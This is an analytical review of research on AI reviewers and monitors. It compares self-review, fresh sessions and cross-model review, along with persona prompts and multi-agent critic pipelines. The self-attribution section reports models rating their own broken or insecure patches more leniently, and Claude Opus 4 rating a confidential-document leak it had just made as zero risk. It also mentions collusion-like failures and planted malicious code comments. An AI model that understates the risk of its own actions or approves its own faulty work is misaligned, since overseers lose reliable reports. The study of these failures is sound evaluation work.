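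None of this tests role prompts directly. Asking for a creative program is different from telling a model to act as an auditor, and the models wrote code rather than reviewing it. A reviewer examines a finished program and may find different parts of the problem hard. Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers left out the largest systems, partly because of cost, and the newer models they included, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, have since been overtaken.

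### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and asked how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters for checking because a reviewer that works out its own answer will object to the maker's answer if it gets a different wrong one, but will approve it if it gets the same one.

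On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

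Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which characteristics were associated with more agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 8. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by another 5 points. Accuracy mattered far more on Helm. Sharing a developer added only 2 points there, but two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74% of their joint errors.

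Buying from another developer also doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

To test how this affects checking, the researchers used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marker had made the same mistake. The inflation was greatest for models from the marker's own developer.

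### Do stronger models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted tests that both programs failed, whatever output each produced. Kim and colleagues counted identical answers only among questions that both models got wrong. Two strong models might rarely fail on the same question but still give the same wrong answer whenever they do.

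The tasks may also explain part of the difference. On the contest problems, weak models often shared crude faults. In one problem, 254 programs were too slow; 209 of them came from four models, and none came from the strongest models. Multiple-choice tests have no close equivalent to such faults. Their hardest questions may have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and either would lead good models to choose the same answer and be marked wrong.

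The choice of comparison models also matters. Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker. The pair with the least overlap (0.80) was GPT-OSS, which got 80% of its programs fully right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which got 45% fully right. Pairs of strong models gained only moderately from voting.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found this pattern when newer models had to choose the better of two responses. It compared six leading models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with five small open-weight models.

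| Pair of models | Mean correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| Two leading models, different developers | 0.42 |
| Two leading models, same developer | 0.40 |
| Two small models | 0.20 |
| One leading and one small model | 0.07 |

Strong models can therefore share many errors with each other and few with weak ones, which would make both earlier findings true. The 0.07 is less useful than it looks, though, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. Many of their errors may have been close to random guesses, which don't correlate with other models' errors. Adding the small models made the panel's errors more independent, but a vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

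Leading models from different developers overlapped as much as those from the same developer, which is the more worrying result for someone choosing a reviewer. GPT, Claude and Grok had an average correlation of 0.56. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.77, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so forecasting probably exaggerates how much the models have in common.

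### Role and persona prompts

The most direct test of personas comes from medical diagnosis. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had one model play several medical specialists, then compared the errors of agents that shared a persona with those of agents that had different personas.

| Model | Error correlation, same persona | Error correlation, different personas |
|---|---|---|
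| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.667 | 0.644 |

A different persona lowered the correlation by 0.04 with one model and 0.02 with the other. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true effect could be zero and is very unlikely to be large in this setting.

Personas may still help produce a wider range of ideas. Five agents with different specialist personas who discussed a case found 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.7% for a vote among 35 answers from the model without personas. But the agents also challenged each other and proposed missing diagnoses, and Coburn and colleagues did not test the same discussion with five agents sharing one persona, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the personas.

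Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested roles closer to those in a review pipeline. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, prompted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a text supported a claim. Across six datasets, the correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic's errors were more distinct on some tasks, and their correlation with the advocate's ranged from 0.29 to 0.98. An instruction to look for faults can therefore make a model err differently, but how much depends heavily on the task. Ji did not compare these agents with a panel of different models, and the agents read each other's arguments, which may have made their errors more alike.

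Rewriting the role prompts did not solve the problem. Ji did this with an automated method, then tested the original panel and seven alternatives on 120 new items. All eight were wrong on the same 49 items.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, compared the effects of changing the prompt and changing the model. Models from seven developers, each given three substantially different prompts, checked whether a product description supported a claim such as "the colour is silver". The correlation between errors was 0.53 when only the prompt differed and 0.34 when the model differed. One model with one prompt was right 88.0% of the time on average. Using three prompts on one model raised this to 89.9%, and using one prompt on three models raised it to 91.8%, about twice the improvement for the same number of calls.

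Varying both the model and the prompt still left judges making many of the same errors. Scarinci and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their 21 combinations of model and prompt had a correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

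Some results are more favourable to changing the prompt. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 31 personas, such as a postcolonial critic and a pirate, and asked which of two stories was more like a third. A vote among all the personas on the best model was right 74.5% of the time, nearly as often as a vote that included all three models (75.8%). Errors were less correlated among personas with a definite method of analysis (0.39) than among everyday characters (0.46), so prompts that specify a method may add more variety. But individual personas on the best model averaged 71.9%, and asking one persona repeatedly might have produced some of the gain from voting.

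Hossain and colleagues also prompted each of their five small models in two formats, either to pick the better response or to rate both responses first. On one dataset, changing a single model's prompt format reduced overlap slightly more than changing the model did. On another, changing the model reduced it far more, by 0.19. Changing the prompt can therefore reduce overlap as much as changing the model, at least when the models are weak.

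In mathematics, mixing prompts made no reliable difference. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had one model attempt each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times and chose the final answer by vote. With the same prompt for every attempt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of prompts, which suggested strategies such as starting with small cases or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach argues that errors in repeated attempts are already nearly independent, but the formula behind this claim gives a negative correlation whatever the data, so only the scores count as evidence.

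## Review in the same conversation, in a fresh session and by another model

Most of the experiments on changing the prompt or the model had several models answer the same question separately, but a reviewer in a pipeline usually sees the finished work and has to accept or reject it. This review can take three forms. The model that did the work can review it in the same conversation, as when a programmer asks a coding agent to check what it has just written. The same model can review it in a fresh session, a new conversation that contains the work but not the exchange that led to it. Or a different model can review it, usually one from another developer.

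On the code-hosting site GitHub, most AI reviews of AI-written code come from the product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 that had both kinds of review. These counts don't show whether the same model wrote and reviewed the code, because a product like GitHub's Copilot can run on Claude or GPT models. A review by the same product may therefore come from a different model, and two products may use the same model.

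### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models judged their own work more kindly when it appeared in their own part of the conversation. Their four main datasets covered the correctness of code patches (changes meant to fix a bug), the security risk of patches, computer-use scenarios such as phishing emails, and a simulated office in which the model could leak confidential documents. They presented the work in three ways:

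- **New context.** A user's message contains the patch and asks the model to rate it.
- **Previous turn.** The patch is in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The user asks the model to write a patch and rate it in a single reply.

For the correctness dataset, each project's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

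| Where the model's own patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which is why the scores became worse at telling them apart.

For the security dataset, the researchers planted code comments, supposedly from the project's maintainers, that asked for insecure features. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, so a careful reviewer should have approved none of them. In one setting, the reviewer was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation implied that it had written the patch itself. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.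 Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

The effect was much weaker when a different model had written the patch. When the researchers inserted such a patch into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. This comparison involves two reviewers, since GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. But when the researchers paired many reviewers with many writers, ratings again rose most when the reviewer and writer were the same model. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that it did not write. Such a test could make review in the same conversation look as good as review in a new one, and the developer would discover the difference only after deploying the pipeline.

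The bias varies by model. In a test on essays the models had not written, three of the ten models became more lenient when an essay was presented as their own, and seven became harsher. The tasks were short, so the study doesn't show what happens to the bias in a session that lasts hours.

### An error or an interest?

An approver who has a share in a forged invoice wants it to pass. If a model had a similar incentive to approve its own work, telling it that it had written a patch should make it more lenient. Khullar and colleagues tested this in new contexts by telling the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. This is good evidence that the leniency depends on the conversation and not on a general incentive to approve its own work. The leniency resembles the priming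 of a nurse who has just heard what the dose is supposed to be.

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation may still have something like an interest in approving it. Developers train models to behave coherently, and a model that has just presented a patch as a fix would contradict itself by calling the patch broken. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a related effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them a chance to change their answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. The effect was much weaker when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

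So telling the model who had produced the work mattered in the latitude experiment but hardly mattered for the patches. The most likely reason is that the two experiments changed different things. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that an answer it could see was not its own, which removed any need to be consistent with it. Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written a patch, but nothing else in the new conversation committed it to defending that patch.

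If the leniency comes from the conversation, a fresh session should remove it, even when the reviewer is the same model. If it comes from the model's stake in its own work, it could return in any session where the model recognises that work, and a developer would need a different reviewer. The results for patches support the first explanation, at least for these models. Khullar and colleagues say that moving the work to a new context is a relatively easy way to avoid the problem. Developers may still prefer to use the same conversation because it is simpler to build and cheaper, since the model has already processed most of the text.

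The result can look the same as collusion to whoever relies on the review. Khullar and colleagues describe "collusion-like failures" in models that are very unlikely to be scheming, meaning deliberately working towards a hidden aim. They conclude that such failures can occur even when a developer has ruled out scheming, and that finding one does not prove that a model is scheming.

### An experiment with 150 planted errors

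*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the largest direct comparison of all three kinds of review, found a much smaller benefit from a fresh session. It used 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the pieces. Song then planted five errors in each, such as making a program for counting business days include Saturdays. Ten review arrangements were each applied three times to every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. The 360 sessions in which the model reviewed its own work came from an earlier paper, Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026).

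A program compared the reviewers' findings with the planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two. If there are five planted errors and a reviewer reports four findings, two of which match, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%.

| Reviewer | Saw the original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
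|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in that conversation | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same model, fresh session | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
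| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

A fresh session without the request scored 1.5 points higher than a review in the same conversation, and GPT-5.4 scored up to 3.7 points higher than the fresh session. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fresh session's F1 fell from 37.2% in the first run to 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

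Song originally reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but that test used only the first run. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one same-conversation run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded the run because those findings may not have been the model's own output. Excluding it raises the p-value for the fresh session's advantage over a single same-conversation review from 0.043 to 0.26 in the earlier paper's three-run test, so the advantage is not significant.

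The fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the same conversation. Song recommends holding any second review in a fresh session. This is reasonable advice, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. For the second review in the same conversation, the script instructed the model to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. Following this instruction would make the model repeat fewer of its earlier correct findings, which lowers its score. The reviews were also often in different languages, and the matching program compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have given the English ones too little credit.

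### Which errors each reviewer found

Two reviewers with similar scores can still be useful together if they find different errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors both reviewers found, divided by the number at least one found. Two fresh sessions of the same model overlapped by 52.2% on average. A fresh session overlapped by 46.1% with GPT-5.4 and by 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overlap with Flash may be lower partly because Flash found so few errors.

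The errors found in fresh sessions overlapped with those found in same-conversation reviews by 59.9%, about as much as the errors from two reviews of the same kind overlapped with each other. So leaving out the conversation did not noticeably change which errors the model found.

Song then counted how many planted errors two reviews found between them.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found by at least one |
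|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of the same model | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh session and one GPT-5.4 review | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two GPT-5.4 reviews | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One fresh session and one GPT-5.4 review, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two fresh sessions. But GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in the first run, as many as the two fresh sessions found together, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from it being a different model. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a fairer test of whether using a different model helps. In that comparison, the mixed pair was ahead by 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2.1 to 10.3).

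The two models' misses were not independent either. The fresh session missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 / 150), but they both missed 65.

Which model scored higher also varied by type of work. On programs, the writer's own model scored highest, with 40.7% in a fresh session compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, every arrangement with another model scored higher (at least 30.1%) than any with the writer's own model (at most 24.5%). Song did not test these differences for significance.

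Using another model also introduces a new kind of false alarm. Song estimates that 9.4% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps or biases in their own knowledge, mostly cases where a model said that a real tool or feature did not exist. Unfamiliarity was also a problem for NASA's outside reviewers.

Song lists several limits. One model wrote all the work, and only one model represented each level of reviewer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of its difference from the writer. Nobody can check the 360 same-model reviews against the model's original output. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was, although none of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files. Nobody checked the matching program's decisions by hand, and the program could credit a finding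 just for pointing to the right line. It also counted any real but unplanned fault as a false alarm, which lowers every F1 score in the table.

### Why a fresh session mattered more in one study

Khullar and colleagues asked reviewers for one rating of a whole patch, which leniency can raise directly, while Song asked for a list of specific faults. A lenient reviewer might find the same faults as a strict one but treat them as less serious, which would change its rating but not its F1.

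The errors also had different origins. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model rated work it had just produced, mistakes included. Song added errors after the work was produced. The same model probably wrote them, but in separate sessions, so the reviewer in the original conversation had not made those mistakes there. Song's setup is closer to the case where Khullar and colleagues inserted patches by other models and found little bias.

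A fresh session also had less room to help in Song's experiment. In the patch experiment, the models separated good work from bad almost perfectly in a new context, so any harm from the conversation was easy to see. Song's reviewer missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors even in a fresh session, where no earlier conversation could have caused the misses.

A fresh session is therefore well worth using when a pipeline depends on a rating or an approval. It hasn't been shown to help find specific faults, but it is easy to try.

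### A model's own mistakes in a fresh session

Planted errors also cannot show whether a model misses the mistakes it tends to make itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied such mistakes in six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as where a finding is or how many there are. Each model then judged answers in a fresh context without being told which model had given them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

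The researchers also had every model judge every other model's wrong answers, to check whether the models were simply lenient towards everyone. After allowing for how lenient each reviewer was and how plausible each writer's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

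Familiar wording might explain some of this, since the models also favoured their own correct answers. But on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, which suggests that shared mistakes also contribute. The gap varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma 4, while Phi-4's preference was slightly stronger for correct answers.

Jin and colleagues also tested a method close to the strictest independent check used in hospitals. The model answered the question again without seeing the original answer. In 79% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. The hospital check relies on a second nurse, whereas here the same model, with the same weights, looked at the image again.

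A narrower question worked better. When the new answer differed from the original, the model turned the disagreement into one small question about the image and answered it without seeing either of the earlier answers. This led it to withdraw 23.9% of its wrong acceptances and 12.1% of its right ones. This modest gain came from changing what the reviewer had to look at. A more specific checklist similarly helped nurses spot medicines meant for another patient.

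Review by a different model does not necessarily solve the problem of natural mistakes. Song reanalysed public data on real errors in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Pairing the writer's own review with one by Claude 3 Opus found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the writer, and the confidence interval included zero. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the reviewers only had to say whether an answer contained an error.

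### When another model helps

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison of 37 open models on nine benchmarks and found that a model from another family was usually the more useful reviewer. It measured the gain from review as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points.

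The gain from review was smallest when models reviewed themselves and largest when the reviewer came from another family. It also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Some newer models may gain little from reviewing themselves because they already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers.

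The advantage of reviewing answers from other model families may come partly from how improvement is measured. Review can add at most 10 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time, but up to 50 points for one that is right 50% of the time. When a strong model reviews other families' answers, many of them come from weaker models, which have more room to improve.

Self-review isn't always too lenient. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and gave the same solutions to three reviewers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

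| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini caught the most wrong answers, but it also rejected 18 of its own 52 correct ones. This did little damage only because it kept the correct answer in 15 of the 18 when it revised the solutions. In the other three, it followed the criticism and ended up wrong. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have made some sound arguments look incomplete.

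The improvement from gpt-oss's review was significant and the improvement from self-review was not, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.238). Llama also came from another developer, but it could solve almost none of the problems and changed no final answers, which suggests that a different model is of little use as a reviewer if it can't judge the work.

Changing a reviewer's role may also change its findings. In a small case study, Song had three leading models audit two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings overlapped by 23% when the same model took different roles and by 15% when different models took the same role, so changing the model made a somewhat larger difference than changing the role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real faults.

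### GitHub's Rubber Duck

In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a review agent for its Copilot command-line tool that uses a model from a different company than the one that wrote the code. When Claude writes the code, a GPT model reviews it. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has "the same blind spots".

GitHub tested the agent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large, difficult programming problems from real projects. Adding GPT-5.4 as a reviewer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6 alone, a stronger model from the same developer. On problems that span at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet with the reviewer scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. In one case, the reviewer found a loop that kept overwriting its own result, which silently dropped three of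 four search categories from every query.

GitHub did not state the size of the gap between Sonnet and Opus, so the 74.7% is hard to interpret. The reviewer added about 3 percentage points if Opus's solve rate was 4 points higher than Sonnet's, and about 9 if it was 12 points higher.

GitHub reported no test with a second Sonnet session as the reviewer. The result shows that Sonnet did better with this reviewer than without one, but not that the reviewer had to come from another developer. A fresh Sonnet session or more computation on each problem might have achieved part of the gain. GPT-5.4 may also be a better programmer than Sonnet, which could explain some of the improvement. To separate these possibilities, GitHub would have to compare same-model and different-model reviewers of similar ability, with the same number of calls.

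In May 2026, GitHub added a Claude reviewer for sessions where GPT writes the code and made GPT-5.5 available as a reviewer for Claude, but it published no new test results.

Rubber Duck is also weaker than the approver in an accounts office, because it cannot block anything. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it can read the code but not change it, and the main agent decides what to do with its criticism. The main agent also usually decides when to request a review, though the user can request one at any time. This resembles the optional checks in the Sydney hospital. A confidently wrong agent may never request a review, or may reject good advice.

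A model may also accept bad advice. In the latitude experiment, Gemma 3 tended to keep answers it could see, but when another model's advice contradicted its answer, it lowered its confidence at least twice as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

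## A pipeline that gives its agents opposing incentives by prompt

The company Isotopes AI has built a system for analysing financial data in which the AI reviewers have a veto, whereas GitHub's Rubber Duck can criticise a program but not stop it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as an office of more than 50 agents with "common goals, but opposing incentives".

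Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that an agent working alone is weak because it decides for itself whether it has finished the task, and nothing challenges that decision. In the Isotopes system, the planner pushes for a clear and complete plan, the executor for something practical, and the critic for correctness. Work reaches the user only if it satisfies all three. The researchers prefer this to a majority vote, because a vote can overrule the one specialist that has noticed a fault.

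They want the agents' errors, as well as their incentives, to be independent. They cite James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. But the paper describes no reward or penalty for any agent. An agent's "incentive" is the job its prompt and the surrounding software give it, which may or may not amount to a real aim.

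### One request through the system

In the paper's main example, a user wants to match nine PDF invoices from three suppliers against a company's expense report. The planner divides the job into eight steps and writes down in advance what a good result must contain. The software runs nothing until the user has reviewed and approved the plan.

At each step, a writer agent writes a program, an executor runs it on the documents, and a critic compares the result with the criteria in the plan. If the critic rejects the result, the writer tries again under the same plan. If the critic keeps rejecting the results, the system prompts the user for help.

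The critic rejected the first version of all three programs for reading invoices. The program for the healthcare supplier failed to extract invoice numbers and needed four attempts to pass. The telecoms program missed dates and the cloud-computing program missed dollar totals, and each needed two attempts. The other five steps passed the first time. The system matched eight of the nine invoices and correctly left the ninth, for $425, unmatched because its payment fell in the next period. The session took 12.8 minutes, about 40% of it spent on retries.

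The critic's objections were useful because a blank total doesn't make a program crash. The later steps would have run normally and produced a plausible wrong answer. But all three objections concerned empty fields, which a few lines of ordinary code can detect. The example is a good argument for checking each step before the next one begins, but it gives little reason to make the checker a rival.

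### What the 522 sessions measured

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues then examined 522 sessions with real users.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Accepted without a retry | 130 |
| Recovered after the code critic objected | 337 |
| Recovered after the chart critic objected | 7 |
| Recovered after the final output critic objected | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

The paper's headline claim is that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. That figure is the share of all 522 sessions that users did not reject (481, or 92.1%), so it includes the 130 sessions in which the critics had nothing to intercept. The system recovered 351 (89.5%) of the 392 sessions that needed a retry.

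A session counted as containing an error if it needed a retry. Nobody checked independently whether the first attempt was wrong, so the counts depended on the judgment of the critics and users. If a critic rejected sound work and then accepted a harmless rewrite, the session counted as a caught error. If a user overlooked a wrong total, the session counted as a success. If 100 of the 351 recovered sessions had started with sound work, the critics would have caught 251 of 292 real errors, or 86%.

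Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. They argue that the process corrects itself because sound work will win approval on a later attempt. That may limit the damage, but it doesn't show how well the critics distinguish good work from bad. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) shows how misleading a catch rate can be without a false-alarm rate. It tested a team of agents that looked for security holes in code. The team flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable samples, but also 84% (86 of 102) of the samples in which the hole had already been fixed, so its flags were almost no guide to whether a hole was there.

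The paper also reports an overhead of 38.6%, which is the share of customers' credits spent on work after the first attempt in the 392 sessions with retries. The retries added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts (7,842 credits on top of 12,484). Neither figure includes the cost of the critics' reviews of the first attempts. Retries took a smaller share of the processing time, 21.8%.

### Which part of the design did the work

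Opposing roles are only one of the ways in which this system differs from a single agent:

- Writers and critics use models from different companies, which can help by itself, as the comparisons of reviewers found.
- Writers start with a cheap model, and the system can switch to a stronger one after a critic objects. A successful retry may therefore owe more to the new writer than to the criticism.
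- Each agent sees only the information that its job requires.
- The planner fixes the criteria before anyone has a result to defend.
- The executor runs the code, which exposes many faults without any critic. The code critic's catches included syntax errors, which normally stop a program from running at all.
- Ordinary software, not a model, decides which agent acts next.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did not remove these features one at a time, so we can't attribute the results to opposing incentives in particular. They compared the whole system with a single leading model on one reconciliation task with a $40 discrepancy. The single model found it in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The full system also took 4.2 minutes, compared with one or two for the single model, so it had more opportunity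 to get the answer right.

They also asked the single model to verify its own answer, and it abandoned the correct answer in three of five trials. This is a reason to be cautious about self-review, but all five trials began with a correct answer, so verification had no errors to fix and could only do harm.

Researchers have removed the critic from other systems, with mixed results. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes four agents that judged scientific ideas. Removing the critic had only a minor effect, but removing the analyst, which broke each idea into parts, made the system accept far more bad ideas. The designers dropped the critic and added a second analyst. *HeurekaBench* (2026) tested a biomedical research agent without a critic, with a critic of its plan, and with a critic of its finished analysis. Whether a critic helped or hurt depended on the underlying model. These results don't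 settle what the critics contribute at Isotopes, but they are reasons not to assume that a critic is the essential part. A direct test would change only the critic's prompt and keep the models, information, criteria and veto the same.

### More effort and better instructions

A prompt can make a reviewer work harder and direct where it looks. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One of their reviewers was Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, which they gave the same tools each time but different prompts.

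| Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a referee report | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| 471 words naming four kinds of error | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| Detailed instructions for checking each kind | 61.0% | 73.3% |

In the astrophysics reviews, the agent wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers when given the detailed prompt and none when given the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools both times. Most of the improvement came from naming the kinds of error to look for. A smaller share of the agent's objections were false with the detailed prompt, so it had not just become more willing to object.

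This is good evidence that a prompt can improve a critic, but the effect depends on the model. GPT-5.5, working without tools, found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt and 61.3% with the detailed one. Where the detailed prompt helped, it did so without setting the reviewer against a rival. If a critic's prompt at Isotopes improves its reviews, that may also be because it describes the job well.

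Even one sentence in a prompt can change how many errors a model finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results section gave 2.25. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt included a sentence instructing them to verify the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures.

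Both models found more errors with the verification prompt. On papers without figures, Qwen's detection rate rose from 11% to 22% and Pixtral's from 18% to 25%. An error counted as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong, so vague complaints could not raise the rate. But the models still missed 78% of the errors. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls in a paper whose tables show it rising. Alharbi did not try the verification prompt on papers without planted errors, so it is unknown how many false alarms the prompt produced.

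### A lower threshold for objecting

A prompt can also change how suspicious a critic has to be before it objects. Suppose a critic checks 1,000 payment orders, of which 900 are sound and 80 have faults it can notice, such as a mistyped digit. The other 20 are in the wrong currency, because the writer and the critic both assume that unmarked amounts are in pounds.

| Instruction to the critic | Noticeable faults found (of 80) | Currency faults found (of 20) | Sound orders rejected (of 900) |
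|---|---|---|---|
| Object only if certain | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| Object if a fault is likely | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Object if in any doubt | 72 | 0 | 180 |

With the last instruction, the critic finds 32 more faults than with the first, but it also rejects 171 more sound orders. None of the added faults are currency faults, because the critic has no doubts about those orders. It may reject a few of them for other reasons, but the writer then won't be told to correct the currency. An instruction to check that every invoice names its currency would find many of these faults without lowering the threshold, but the developer would have to know already that the critic misses them.

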